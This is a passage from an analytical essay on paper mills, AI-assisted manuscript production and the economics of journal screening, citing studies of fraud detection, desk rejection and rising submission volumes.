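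Profit is harder to work out because the advertisements don't include the mills' costs. The largest cost may be placement. One editor reported an offer of $3,000 for every paper accepted from a particular mill, which would use up all the revenue from a typical five-author paper. A mill that pays such sums must charge more than the median price or reserve the payments for journals that customers value highly. Open-access journals may also charge an APC, which the mill or its customers must pay.

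If a ghostwriter needs 40 hours at $10 an hour and AI cuts the job to two hours, the mill saves $380 per paper. For a paper that sells for $3,000, that is about 13% of revenue, a useful but not transformative gain. The Indian mill would get less than $750 for five places, so the same saving is more than half of its revenue. If the wage and hours are roughly right, AI helps the cheapest mills most, and these sell mainly into small regional journals and conference proceedings.

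### Which costs AI cuts

*Confronting the inevitable* (Singer, 2025), a letter responding to the Northwestern study, argues that the marginal cost of fraud is heading towards zero. This is close to true for generating a manuscript but much less true for the rest of a mill's work. Mills do not publish accounts, so the assessments in this table are inferences from how each stage works.

| Stage | Main cost to the mill | Effect of generative AI |
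|---|---|---|
| Finding customers | Advertising, negotiating, keeping customers' trust | Small |
| Text | Ghostwriters' time | Removes most of it |
| Images | Copying or altering pictures that readers may recognise | Large, since a new picture has no published original |
| Data | Inventing numbers that agree with each other | Large, though errors still need fixing |
| Authors | Recruiting real people with real affiliations | Almost none |
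| Placement | Contacts with editors, reviewer accounts, fees | Small, though AI can vary the wording of fake reviews |
| Replacing lost journals | Finding new contacts | Almost none |

The savings on text are the best documented. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, used language models to turn three published health papers into apparently new ones by changing the wording and slightly altering the numbers. Each took about two hours, mostly spent correcting errors. iThenticate, software that publishers use to find copied text, gave them overall similarity scores of 26%, 19% and 14%, with no more than 5% from any single source, so none would have triggered the usual warning. Three papers are too few to estimate how often this would work, and the team didn't claim that they would get past a careful editor, though a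 mill with a cooperative editor wouldn't need them to.

Poor AI-generated images can still get published. According to the Swiss research magazine Horizons, *Scientific Reports* published an article on autism in November 2025 with an infographic that contained nonsense words and human legs sticking through solid objects. Apparently nobody noticed these errors before publication.

AI can also take business away from mills. A customer who can produce a passable manuscript with a chatbot will pay a mill only to get it accepted. Brian Perron, a professor of social work who has written about the trade, told Retraction Watch that mills are probably handing production over to AI while still managing the route to publication. If he is right, mills will increasingly resemble brokers, and what they still charge for a place on a paper will mostly be for access to journals.

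Limited price data fits this. In June and July 2024, well after language models had become common, the Indian mill twice raised its price for places on conference papers. But the data covers only one month of advertisements from one seller.

### How fast the trade is growing

To estimate growth, Richardson and colleagues combined experts' lists of suspected mill papers, which covered 32,786 articles. The annual number of suspected papers was doubling every 1.5 years (about 59% growth a year), compared with every 3.3 years for retracted papers (about 23%) and every 15 years for all scientific articles (about 5%). Journals had retracted 28.7% of the suspected papers for which the team had records. By extrapolation, the researchers expect that only about a quarter will ever be retracted.

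The listed papers are suspected, not proven, to be fraudulent, and the lists reflect where experts have looked. If more people began searching for mill papers in the late 2010s, or got better at it, the count would rise even if the mills' output did not. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that large-scale fraud may always have existed and only recently come to light. The gap between 59% and 23% is wide enough that some real growth seems likely, but the 1.5-year figure is a poor basis for projecting the total far into the future.

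### What a flagged paper is

*Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, BMJ, 2026) applied a text classifier to 2,647,471 cancer papers published between 1999 and 2024 and flagged 261,245 of them, or 9.87%, as resembling mill papers. The researchers trained the classifier on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 cancer papers that journals had retracted as mill products and an equal number of presumably genuine ones. It uses BERT, an older type of language model that is well suited to sorting text, to score each sentence for its resemblance to mill papers, and then averages the scores.

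The classifier flags papers whose titles and abstracts resemble those of retracted mill papers. A flag does not establish that anybody sold the paper or invented its data. Scancar and colleagues note that the classifier may also flag honest work that a mill copied, or papers whose authors imitated a mill paper without knowing what it was.

In tests on papers it had not seen, the classifier caught 87% of the mill papers. It cleared 96% of the genuine papers in one test and 99% in the other. Even a 4% error rate produces many false flags when most papers are genuine. If 100 of every 1,000 cancer papers came from mills, the classifier would catch 87 of them and wrongly flag 36 of the other 900. Scancar and colleagues estimate that about 30% of its flags would be false in this case.

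Their assumption doesn't quite fit their result, though, because under it the classifier would have flagged 12.3% of papers, and it flagged 9.87%. If the first test's error rate is right, a 9.87% flag rate means that about 7% of the papers came from mills and nearly 40% of the flags were false. If the second test's error rate is right, about 10% of the papers came from mills and fewer than one flag in ten was false.

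Both calculations depend on the genuine papers used for testing, which were not typical. To keep hidden mill papers out of this group, Scancar and colleagues chose papers from elite journals and from countries with few or no retractions for mill activity, such as Sweden and Finland. An ordinary paper from a Chinese hospital may look more like a mill paper than these do, and the tests contained few such papers. A classifier that wrongly flagged about 10% of ordinary papers could produce the headline figure even if the literature contained no mill papers. Other evidence about mills makes a literature free of them very unlikely, but the figure still depends heavily on an error rate that nobody has measured on typical papers.

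The concern matters because the classifier flagged 36% of papers from Chinese institutions, compared with 2% of those from the United States. Scancar and colleagues reply that it cannot simply be reacting to Chinese authors' English, since 90% of the mill papers it missed came from China. But half the papers in the tests were mill papers, and 47% of all the test papers came from China, including few of the genuine ones. Roughly nine in ten of the mill papers must therefore have been Chinese, and one would expect the same share among those the classifier missed, so the 90% figure is weak evidence against the concern.

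Better support comes from a separate check on 873 papers that other researchers had reported for using wrong or unverifiable genetic sequences or cell lines. The classifier used only titles and abstracts, which don't normally reveal such mistakes, yet it flagged about 72% of the papers. It therefore has some value as a guide to which papers to examine. Three journals now use it to screen cancer manuscripts, and their staff make the final decision on each one.

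### One dataset, hundreds of papers

Mills can also produce papers without inventing anything. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) has interviewed and examined thousands of Americans in every two-year round since 1999, and anyone can download the results. Its latest round has more than 700 variables. An author picks one that might influence health, such as vitamin D, and one condition, such as depression. Free software fetches the data, and a standard statistical model estimates whether the two are related after adjusting for age, sex and other factors. Changing either variable gives another paper with almost the same methods section.

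In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) report finding 341 papers of this kind. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. Their search was deliberately narrow, so the true number is probably higher.

The papers covered 169 possible influences and 138 conditions, which make more than 23,000 pairs. If none of these pairs were truly related and researchers tested each one once, about 1,170 would still pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and only those would be written up. Researchers can also choose which survey years to include. Of the 14 papers on one measure of inflammation, only four used all the available years.

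Suchak and colleagues looked more closely at 28 papers that each linked depression to some factor, sometimes one already studied. All 28 reported a significant result, but only 13 remained significant after a correction for testing 28 hypotheses on the same data. The correction is lenient because it counts only the published tests.

Maupin and colleagues then searched for papers that studied the same question in the same population. They found 411 published between January 2021 and July 2025, covering 156 pairs of variables. Six papers published in a single year covered one pair, oxidative balance score and chronic kidney disease. The number of duplicates rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled.

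These papers use real data, and their calculations may be correct. Such a paper is a marginal submission if its named authors wrote it, but a fabricated one if a mill wrote it and sold the authorship. An editor can't tell which it is by checking the numbers.

Suchak and colleagues offered editors a template rejection letter, adapted from one for a similar flood of genetic studies, which says that such papers have become very easy to produce and add little or nothing. They also proposed that NHANES require users to register, as the UK Biobank does, so that each paper would carry an account number. PLOS and Frontiers, two large open-access publishers, have changed their policies on papers from public health datasets, and the *Journal of Global Health* has issued reporting guidelines called GRABDROP, meant to prevent duplicates and misuse of statistics as well as mill papers. Maupin and colleagues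 warn that stricter rules may have diverted weak papers to other journals without reducing their number. The policies target a recognisable type of paper, and producers could switch to other public datasets.

### How much of this is AI

Most of the documented growth in mill papers happened before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Richardson and colleagues based their growth rates on papers published up to 2020. The suspicious reviewer accounts were most active in early 2018, and the Russian site with more than 1,000 advertisements opened that December. In the BMJ study, the share of flagged cancer papers rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in 2022, then fell slightly. Ghostwriters, templates and cooperative editors were evidently enough for the industry to grow very quickly.

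Scancar and colleagues suggest publishers' efforts against mills, new templates written with AI, and delays in adding recent papers to the database as possible explanations for the fall after 2022. They trained their classifier on papers that mostly predate language models, so a mill that switched to AI-generated text could disappear from the count without selling fewer papers. The fall therefore can't show that AI made no difference.

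The NHANES papers are better evidence for AI's influence, but they aren't conclusive either. Journals published 33 of them in 2022, already about eight times the earlier yearly average, and must have received nearly all of those before ChatGPT existed. Ready-made software for the survey probably helped start the surge. The much steeper rise afterwards, especially in duplicates, fits what quick AI rewriting would produce, but it also came as more people were learning how easy such papers were to write.

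Even if AI caused the later rise, the papers don't show whether mills were using it. Maupin and colleagues say they cannot tell mills apart from researchers who use AI to publish outside their own field, but they also see no plausible explanation for the surge other than hidden common authorship. These statements are in tension. Several groups following the same online tutorial would also send near-identical papers to journals within months of each other, especially if they chose from a limited set of popular variables.

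Stronger evidence of a link would have to come from the mills themselves, for example from their internal messages or prices. If AI had made manuscripts much cheaper to produce and mills competed with one another, authorship prices should have fallen after 2022, especially where writing made up much of the cost. The BuyTheBy advertisements run from 2020 to 2026 and could be used to test this, though the first analysis of them did not. The Indian mill's median charge for first authorship of a textbook did fall sharply, from about $180 to $84, but the drop came between June and December 2022, too early for ChatGPT to explain much of it.

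## The gatekeeper's calculation

An editor who opens a manuscript doesn't know whether it came from a paper mill, a lone fabricator or an honest team. Checking it more closely makes the journal less likely to publish a bad paper, but leaves less time for the rest of the queue. Whether the extra checking is worthwhile depends on how much work each submission takes to handle and how much harm a bad one would do.

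### What one submission costs

Software is the smallest cost. Scholastica, which sells a peer review system to journals, charges $500 a year plus $10 per submission, or $8 for journals that receive at least 500 submissions a year. A journal with 1,000 submissions a year would therefore pay $8.50 for each.

Staff and editors cost more. In his essay for The Scholarly Kitchen, Vines assumed that a desk rejection costs a journal $20, a rejection after review $100 and an acceptance $250, not counting production. He estimated that journals receive about 15 million submissions a year, desk-reject half, reject 20% after review and accept 30%, at a total cost of about $1.5 billion a year. Another five million junk manuscripts would add $100 million even if editors desk-rejected them all.

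Vines suspects that his figures are too low, and the cost of an editor's time supports this. In his post *Claude Code 32*, the economist Scott Cunningham estimates that an editor's first assessment of a paper takes about 30 minutes. At $46 an hour, roughly the hourly pay of a researcher earning $90,000 a year, that half hour alone costs $23.

Reviewers' time costs the most. LeBlanc, Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific sinkhole*, asked reviewers how long they spent on manuscripts in 2020 and valued the hours using each person's salary. The median first review took four hours, worth $179, and the median re-review took two hours, worth $72. The table combines these figures with Vines's, assuming two reviewers per paper and one re-review for each accepted paper.

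| Outcome | Cost to the journal | Reviewers' time | Value of that time | Reviewers' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk rejection | $20 | None | $0 | 0% |
| Rejection after review | $100 | 8 hours | $358 | 78% |
| Acceptance | $250 | 10 hours | $430 | 63% |

With Vines's mix of outcomes, the average submission costs the journal $105 and its reviewers about $200 in time. The $200 usually doesn't appear in journals' accounts, since 87.5% of the people LeBlanc and colleagues surveyed had never received any compensation for a review. Universities and research institutes probably pay for most of this time through salaries, according to Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021) in *A billion-dollar donation*.

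These are rough figures. LeBlanc and colleagues recruited mainly through social media, and 44% of their respondents worked in Canada. Aczel and colleagues assumed six hours per review, based on earlier surveys whose answers ranged from five to eight and a half hours, and estimated that reviewers spent about 130 million hours on journal papers in 2020. All of these surveys rely on people's memory of their hours, and people tend to overestimate. But reviewers' share would still be large even if the true hours were half those reported.

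Checks aimed specifically at fraud add to the gatekeeper's burden. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Can you take a quick look at this manuscript* (2026) argues that they mainly take up the attention of editors, who have to interpret the results and follow up on them, though publishers often think of the checks as software purchases.

### When a check pays

Let *s* be the share of submissions that are bad, *d* the chance that a check catches a bad one, *L* the loss from letting one through and *k* the verification cost. Checking a submission pays when

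*s* × *d* × *L* > *k*

If one submission in ten is bad, a check catches half of the bad ones, and each one that gets through does $1,000 of damage, the check is worth up to $50 per submission. If the share rises to 30%, the check is worth up to $150. More fabricated papers therefore increase both the value of each check and the number of checks needed.

Marginal submissions, by contrast, make integrity checks less valuable per submission. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers, 100 of them fabricated, and then another 1,000 that are accurate but trivial. The fabricated share falls from 10% to 5%, so the same check is now worth only $25 per submission. An editor would gain more from a quick way of spotting trivial work. Bichler and Gopal derive a rule for dividing effort between the two tasks. The value of better screening for significance, relative to better screening for errors, equals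 the ratio of marginal to flawed submissions, adjusted for deterrence and for bad papers that reviewers endorse anyway. Without those adjustments, the ratio in this example is ten to one.

The size of *L* depends on whose losses count. A journal that publishes a fabricated paper damages its reputation and may have to investigate and retract the paper. Other people lose more. Researchers may spend months trying to build on the result, and doctors may act on it. Honest authors lose too, because each bad paper a journal accepts makes the others look less reliable. Bichler and Gopal assume that an acceptance is worth its full value multiplied by the share of the journal's accepted papers that are genuine. On that assumption, if 15 of 300 accepted papers are junk, every honest author's acceptance loses 5% of its value.

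Suppose a fabricated paper costs the journal $1,000 and everyone else $9,000. Asking authors for raw data and examining it costs $200 per submission and catches half of the fabricated papers, which are a tenth of all submissions. The check saves the journal an average of only $50 per submission, so a journal that considers only its own interests won't do it. The journal and everyone else together save $500 per submission, two and a half times what the check costs. A journal that collects an APC for each paper it accepts has even less reason to check, because it loses the fee when it rejects a paper.

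Reviewers' unpaid time, by contrast, encourages journals to check more. A journal that pays $100 of the $458 it costs to review and reject a paper has reason to request reviews even when they are worth less than $458. So the case that gatekeepers check too little is strongest for checks they pay for themselves, such as examining data or hiring a statistician, which are also among the most useful against fabrication. Funders and companies that pay for vulnerability reports have a better incentive to check than journals do, because they lose money when a fraud succeeds.

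### Screening before reading

The rule also ignores the harm of turning away honest work, which depends heavily on how common fabrication is. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 submissions, 10% of them fabricated, and runs a screen that catches 90% of fabricated papers and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. The screen flags 90 of the 100 fabricated papers and 45 of the 900 honest ones, so a third of the 135 flagged papers are honest.

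| Share of submissions fabricated | Fabricated papers flagged | Honest papers flagged | Honest share of flagged papers | Fabricated papers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 73% | 2 |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 33% | 10 |
| 30% | 270 | 35 | 11% | 30 |

The screen is equally accurate in every row, but a journal could trust its flags more when more of the papers it receives are fabricated. A journal that receives few fabricated papers would mostly be accusing honest authors if it acted on the flags alone.

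A screen is more useful for deciding where to spend expert time than for deciding what to reject. In the 10% case, two thirds of the 135 flagged papers are fabricated, compared with about 1.2% of the other 865. Suppose a follow-up check costs $100 and catches 80% of the fabricated papers it examines. Checking a flagged paper is then worthwhile if letting a fabrication through would cost more than about $190. That threshold rises to $1,250 if the journal checks every paper, and to about $10,800 for an unflagged paper. Reading each flagged paper for half an hour takes about 68 hours, compared with 500 for the whole queue.

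These figures assume that fabricators don't react. If they can run the same screen before submitting, they will revise their papers until the papers pass, and more fabricated papers will end up among the 865.

### Fixed capacity

The checking rule considers one submission at a time, but reviewers' hours are limited, so even a check that would be worthwhile on its own may not be the best use of them. Fourie (2026), in *The Price of Submission*, measures a journal's capacity in completed review reports. The number of reports a journal needs is the number of submissions, times the share that pass desk review, times the reports per reviewed paper. Aczel and colleagues assume that, of every 100 submissions, journals desk-reject 45, reject 25 after two reviews each and accept 30 after three, which requires 140 reports. At six hours per report, 1,000 submissions need 8,400 hours of reviewing, more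 than four people could do in a year of full-time work.

If the number of referee reports can't grow, the share of papers that pass the desk has to shrink as submissions increase. Cunningham calculates this share for a journal that starts by desk-rejecting half its submissions. The table applies his percentages to a journal with 1,000 submissions a year and adds the time its editors would spend on first assessments, at half an hour each.

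| Submissions a year | Sent to reviewers | Desk-rejected | Desk rejection rate | Editors' reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 50% | 500 hours |
| 2,000 | 500 | 1,500 | 75% | 1,000 hours |
| 5,000 | 500 | 4,500 | 90% | 2,500 hours |

At five times the volume, reading time exceeds one full-time job, so desk rejection protects reviewers by shifting the load to editors. If an editor doesn't raise the rejection rate, a backlog builds up instead. Cunningham uses Little's law from queueing theory, under which the number of papers under review equals the number entering review per year multiplied by the average review time in years. A journal that sends out 500 papers a year and takes three months over each has 125 under review at any time. If it sends out 1,000 and its reviewers can still finish only 500, the backlog grows by 500 papers a year.

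Submissions could plausibly reach two or five times their current volume. Cunningham points to the roughly 80% of economists with PhDs who publish almost nothing and could now start submitting. For comparison, *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites publishers' figures showing that submissions rose by about 20% at Elsevier and more than 30% at Springer Nature in 2025. One year of such growth would raise the required desk rejection rate from 50% to about 58% with Elsevier's growth and 62% with Springer Nature's.

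Editors are already moving in this direction. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Growth Always Good News* (2026) reports that desk rejections grew by 72% between 2022 and 2025, while all decisions on submissions grew by 43%. Editors issued 1.69 desk rejections for every acceptance in 2022 and 2.49 in 2025. These figures imply that acceptances grew by about 17%, so capacity was not completely fixed. Journals either found more reviewers or asked for less reviewing per paper, but the figures don't show which.

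Reiter (2026) reports in *Desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity* that *TACL*, a computational linguistics journal, now desk-rejects two thirds of its submissions in some months. He used to doubt desk rejection because he thought authors who had worked on a paper for months deserved some feedback. He changed his mind because so many new submissions are machine-written or come from people who only want to improve their CVs.

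The harm from a 90% desk rejection rate depends on how well editors can judge a paper in half an hour. If they can reliably pick out the best 500, a larger queue mainly takes more of their time. If they choose almost at random, a good paper's chance of reaching a reviewer falls from one in two to one in ten. Cunningham expects their judgement to get worse, because AI assistance removes the clumsy writing and obvious errors that used to make weak papers easy to reject.

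An editor could instead use an AI tool to assess the papers that reviewers have no time for. Fourie (2026), in *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation*, compares this with rejecting them unread. Using the tool can weaken approval as a signal of quality, because readers can't tell papers that passed the tool from papers an expert has read. Rejecting papers unread also weakens the signal, because the good ones join the pool of unapproved papers and raise its average quality. Which effect is larger depends on how common good work is.

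Joshua Gans, another economist, replied to Cunningham that AI is unlikely to make journals collapse. Cunningham accepts that authors and journals will adjust in the long run, but worries about what happens before they do. His arithmetic can't settle the disagreement because it takes the number of submissions and the supply of reviewers as given.

### Whom to check

An editor who can't check everyone can choose whom to check. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models readers who know each author's reputation, which he defines as the probability that a paper by that author is correct. A reader can ignore a paper, trust it without checking, or verify it and use it only if it is correct. In Kuhle's example, using a correct result is worth 1 and using an incorrect one does damage of 2. For an author with reputation *ρ* and a verification cost of *k*, the average payoffs are:

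- 0 for ignoring the paper
- *ρ* − 2(1 − *ρ*) for trusting it
- *ρ* − *k* for verifying it

Verifying beats ignoring when *ρ* is above *k*, because the author is right often enough to justify the effort. It beats trusting when *ρ* is below 1 − *k*/2, because the author is wrong often enough to be worth checking. When *k*, the effort of verifying, is 0.2, readers check authors with reputations from 0.2 to 0.9, ignore those below and trust those above. When *k* is 0.5, they check only those from 0.5 to 0.75. When *k* reaches two thirds, they check no one, trust authors with reputations of at least two thirds and ignore the rest.

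The verification cost in this model is the value of the attention that a check uses up. Readers have a fixed amount of attention, and each check takes a fixed amount of effort. When writing becomes cheaper, authors write more papers, which compete for the same attention and make it more valuable. Kuhle shows that the outcome depends on a single quantity:

attention × writing cost ÷ effort per check

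Halving the cost of writing changes who gets checked in the same way as halving the number of reviewers or doubling the time each check takes. Kuhle plots a version of the model in which reputations are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In that version, a 63% fall in the cost of writing narrows the range of reputations that readers check from 0.2–0.9 to 0.5–0.75. A 90% fall from the same starting point narrows it to about 0.62–0.69, or about 7% of authors.

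Faster checking can reverse this, but only if the effort per check falls by a larger proportion than the cost of writing. In one of Kuhle's examples, attention is scarce at first, then the cost of writing halves and the effort per check falls to a quarter. The ratio of writing cost to checking effort doubles, and readers have enough attention to verify every paper.

Kuhle also applies the model to journals, which can ignore a paper by desk-rejecting it, verify it through full peer review, or trust it by accepting it on reputation or after a lighter review. He cites an experiment by Huber and colleagues in which reviewers assessed the same paper with different author names shown or none. When the only name shown was that of the Nobel laureate co-author, 23% wanted to reject it, compared with 48% when no names were shown and 65% when only the junior co-author was named. This shows that reputation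 already strongly affects reviewers' judgements, but not that it affects them more when the queue is longer.

The model probably fits unknown authors better than famous ones, because editors can easily desk-reject unknown authors but few journals publish anyone's work without review. The model also assumes that reputations are accurate, which cheap generation makes less likely. An author who built a good name before AI can start submitting careless machine-written papers and keep the old reputation for years. Paper mills sell authorship to people with real university posts, so some of their papers will carry names that readers trust. Kuhle's readers don't check authors whose reputation is above an upper limit, so a fraudster would do best to borrow a name just above it. That limit falls as writing gets cheaper.

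### When cheap cues stop working

Editors rely more on reputation when they can learn less from a quick look at the paper. The writing is one thing they can judge quickly, and *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, published in *Science* in December 2025, measured how much it has changed. Keigo Kusumegi of Cornell University and his colleagues collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities).

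To find papers written with an LLM's help, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the words in the two versions. They then looked for the model's vocabulary in later abstracts. After authors began using LLMs, they posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN than similar authors who didn't.

The researchers scored the complexity of each manuscript's prose by sentence length and syllables per word, then checked whether preprints from 2023 onwards had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. In all three archives, complex prose went with a higher chance of publication for human-written papers and a lower chance for LLM-assisted ones. Promotional language followed the same pattern. The researchers then repeated the test on 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference that publishes its reviews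 even for rejected papers, and found the same pattern in reviewers' scores.

These findings have several limits. The researchers didn't assign anyone to use an LLM, and people who choose to use one may differ from those who don't. The detector checks only abstracts and misses heavily edited AI text, so some AI-assisted papers end up in the human group. Publication also depends on reviewers, who may reject papers because they dislike the sound of AI prose, whatever the quality of the research. This would produce some of the same reversal. The ICLR test doesn't rule that out, because its scores also come from reviewers.

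Galdin and Silbert could observe the effect on decisions more directly, because Freelancer.com records what employers click on and whom they hire. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model score each application from 0 to 18, mostly on whether it engaged with the details of the job, and set the score for those details to zero if the worker had copied the text from another application.

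The average score rose from 5.2 before ChatGPT's release to 7.5 in the later period, while the value that employers placed on one standard deviation of extra tailoring fell from about $26 to $14.85. Scores had also become more spread out, so the value of one extra point on the scale fell more steeply, from an estimated $9 to about $3.

In the same data, the average job drew 29 applications before LLMs and 63 after. Employers seriously considered about 12 of them before and 17 after, so the share they considered fell from roughly 40% to 27%. Reading five more applications took little effort, but employers learned less from what they read.

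In Galdin and Silbert's simulation of a market without written signals, employers hired less able workers but paid them about 5% less, and their overall gain from hiring rose slightly. Workers lost about 4%, even counting the effort they saved by not writing. If other gatekeepers also lose little when their selection gets worse, they have little reason to pay for better checks. Journals, though, don't save money by accepting weaker papers, so worse selection may hurt them more.

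*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), another study of freelancers' cover letters, also found that the letters had become less informative, but found no evidence of a change in wages or in how many jobs employers filled. Its explanation is that employers could turn to other credible signals, and it warns that markets without them could suffer more. Journals have some alternatives, such as shared data and an author's record, but both take longer to assess than a page of prose.

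An editor might respond by demanding more from authors, such as extra experiments or robustness checks. In Achim's model, this works less well as production gets cheaper. An editor who can't observe quality uses the scope of a project to sort researchers, because weaker ones find ambitious work harder to imitate. When AI makes imitation easier, the editor has to demand still more scope to separate the groups, and reviewers have to check all of it. Eventually this takes more reviewer time than any journal has. Beyond some point, cheaper production cannot increase the amount of verified knowledge and may reduce it, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions. This harm would not occur if the editor could observe quality directly.

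Bichler and Gopal suggest that reviewers ignore polish altogether. In their model, authors divide effort between the substance of a paper and its presentation, and a journal improves research only if reviewers don't reward presentation too much relative to substance. When presentation takes less effort, the amount of reward that is safe falls, so reviewers who did no harm when good prose was hard to produce can start doing harm without changing their habits. Reviewers do reward presentation; in an experiment Bichler and Gopal cite, economists rated working papers more highly after a language editor had improved them. A review form that asks about the contribution first and disregards polish would avoid this problem, but it would lose some accuracy, because writing quality is still informative about many submissions.

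## What the submission floods show

The number of papers an editor has to desk-reject depends on how fast submissions grow. Publishers, preprint servers, conferences and funders released many submission figures in 2026, and almost all show steep rises. The figures are hard to compare because some cover a month or quarter and others whole years. They also combine fabricated, marginal and honest submissions.

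### Journals

ScholarOne, a system that many publishers use to handle manuscripts, has some of the broadest data on journal submissions. Josh Dahl, who runs it, reports that its journals received 33% more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2025. The increase a year earlier was 17%. But Hansen (2026), in *The Pressure Point*, puts the total for all of 2025 at 3.86 million, only 7% more than in 2024. If the 17% refers to the first quarter alone, and the quarters of 2024 were about equal, submissions in the rest of 2025 grew by only about 4%. Growth could also slow after the first quarter of 2026.

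Submissions grew fastest at the smallest journals. Journals that received fewer than 15 submissions a quarter in 2025 got 81% more in early 2026, while those that received more than 1,500 got 20% more. Dahl says this could be healthy growth, as researchers find journals open to them, or a wave of low-effort AI-assisted papers aimed at the journals least able to screen them out.

Some of the growth at the smallest journals is probably a statistical effect. A journal that normally gets 15 papers a quarter but happened to get 10 in early 2025 counts among the smallest, and when it returns to normal it appears to grow by 50%. The absolute increases are also small. An 81% increase on 10 papers is about 8 more, while a 20% increase on 1,500 is 300 more. Even so, the smallest journals often rely on part-time editors, and finding reviewers for eight extra papers can be a lot of work for them.

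Submissions to the large publishers also rose. Achim cites company reports in which Elsevier's went from 3.5 million in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025, and Springer Nature's grew by more than 30% to 3.1 million. By comparison, the number of published scientific papers grew by about 4–6% a year over much of the twentieth century. Both publishers' submissions grew several times as fast as ScholarOne's did in the same year, perhaps partly because a publisher's count also goes up when it launches or buys a journal, or passes a rejected manuscript to another of its journals.

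### One journal in detail

These totals don't show how much of the writing came from AI. The most detailed evidence on that comes from *Organization Science*, a leading management journal whose editors studied its records. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) analysed all 6,957 first submissions from January 2021 to February 2026 and the 10,389 reviews typed into the journal's system.

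They ran each abstract through Pangram, a commercial detector that scores text from 0 (human-written) to 1 (AI-generated). An independent evaluation in 2025 found that Pangram wrongly flagged fewer than one human text in 1,000 and missed between 0.5% and 4% of AI texts. The team also scored 230 full manuscripts to see whether the abstracts reflected the whole paper. Papers with high-scoring abstracts had high scores throughout, but some papers with low-scoring abstracts also contained a lot of AI text, so the abstract scores probably understate AI use.

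The journal received 42% more submissions from January 2024 to November 2025 than from January 2022 to November 2023. Gartenberg and colleagues describe this as the rise since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but their earlier period includes the first year after the release. If submissions grew during that year, the full increase may be larger. The two periods start two years apart, so a 42% rise is about 19% a year, close to Elsevier's rate.

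By February 2026, more than half of submissions showed some AI writing. The table covers the 4,715 submissions that arrived after ChatGPT's release.

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Share of all submissions | Desk-rejected | Share of all papers sent to reviewers | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 58% | 44% | 63% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 16% | 39% | 19% | 13.1% |
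| 30–70% | 717 | 15% | 57% | 13% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 10% | 70% | 6% | 3.2% |

Papers with scores above 70% rarely advanced far in the process, and they made up only 6% of the papers that reviewers saw. Most of the extra work fell on editors. To keep up, the journal had to roughly double its volunteer editors, from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to 60. Some deputy editors now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year.

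It is less clear that AI made the papers worse. Submissions with higher AI scores were more likely to be desk-rejected, even after the team adjusted for how easy the abstract was to read. But when they compared papers by the same author, the link between AI use and the decision was no longer statistically significant. Heavy AI use may be more common among authors whose papers would have done badly anyway. The comparison may also be too weak to detect a real effect, because the 6,957 submissions came from 11,887 authors, most of whom probably appear only once.

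Gartenberg and colleagues think editors judged these papers on their merits, probably without noticing that AI had written them. That is plausible for 2023, but by 2025 many editors knew the style of AI writing well, and some may have rejected papers because of it.

The team also tested whether pressure to publish contributed to the rise. Many business schools reward papers in a fixed list of journals, such as the one the University of Texas at Dallas introduced in 2005 to rank schools. The team identified 48 schools whose output in those journals rose markedly after the list appeared, and matched each with a school that had a similar record before 2005 but responded less. After ChatGPT's release, the 48 schools each sent about 0.1 more submissions a month than the matched schools did, and the whole difference came from papers with AI scores of 15% or more.

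The break-even formula predicts this for honest and dishonest authors alike, because when an attempt costs less, people make more attempts where the reward is larger. But it amounts to about five extra submissions a month from all 48 schools, a small part of the rise. The gap shrank to 0.07 a month when the team left out schools in mainland China and Hong Kong.

By early 2026, more than 30% of the reviews also showed some AI writing. Among reviews of the same manuscript, after allowing for each reviewer's habits, those with more AI text were harder to read and discussed theory more and data less. Less attention to data is bad for a gatekeeper worried about fabrication, because invented results are most likely to show there. These reviews had no detectable effect on editors' decisions, perhaps because editors gave them less weight.

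### Preprint servers and conferences

arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, compared with 20,569 in September 2024 and 9,869 in September 2016, according to Boboris (2026) in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, or one for every four or five papers. At this volume even routine queries add up to a lot of work.

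Most of the doubling seems to be recent. Achim cites arXiv totals of 248,823 submissions in 2024 and 284,486 in 2025, so the 2025 average was about 23,700 a month. September 2026 was 70% above that. The season doesn't explain the jump, because September 2024 was close to its year's monthly average. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that October 2026 set another record, with 42,152 submissions, even though arXiv had just begun to limit how many papers each person may submit.

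Submissions to machine learning conferences have grown even more over a longer period. NeurIPS, one of the largest, received 9,122 papers in 2021, 21,575 in 2025 and 30,709 in 2026, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026). With about three reviews per paper, the 2026 conference needed some 92,000 reviews. Arbuzov and colleagues assume two hours per review, which makes 184,000 hours, or 92 people working full-time for a year. Three quarters of those hours went to papers that the conference rejected.

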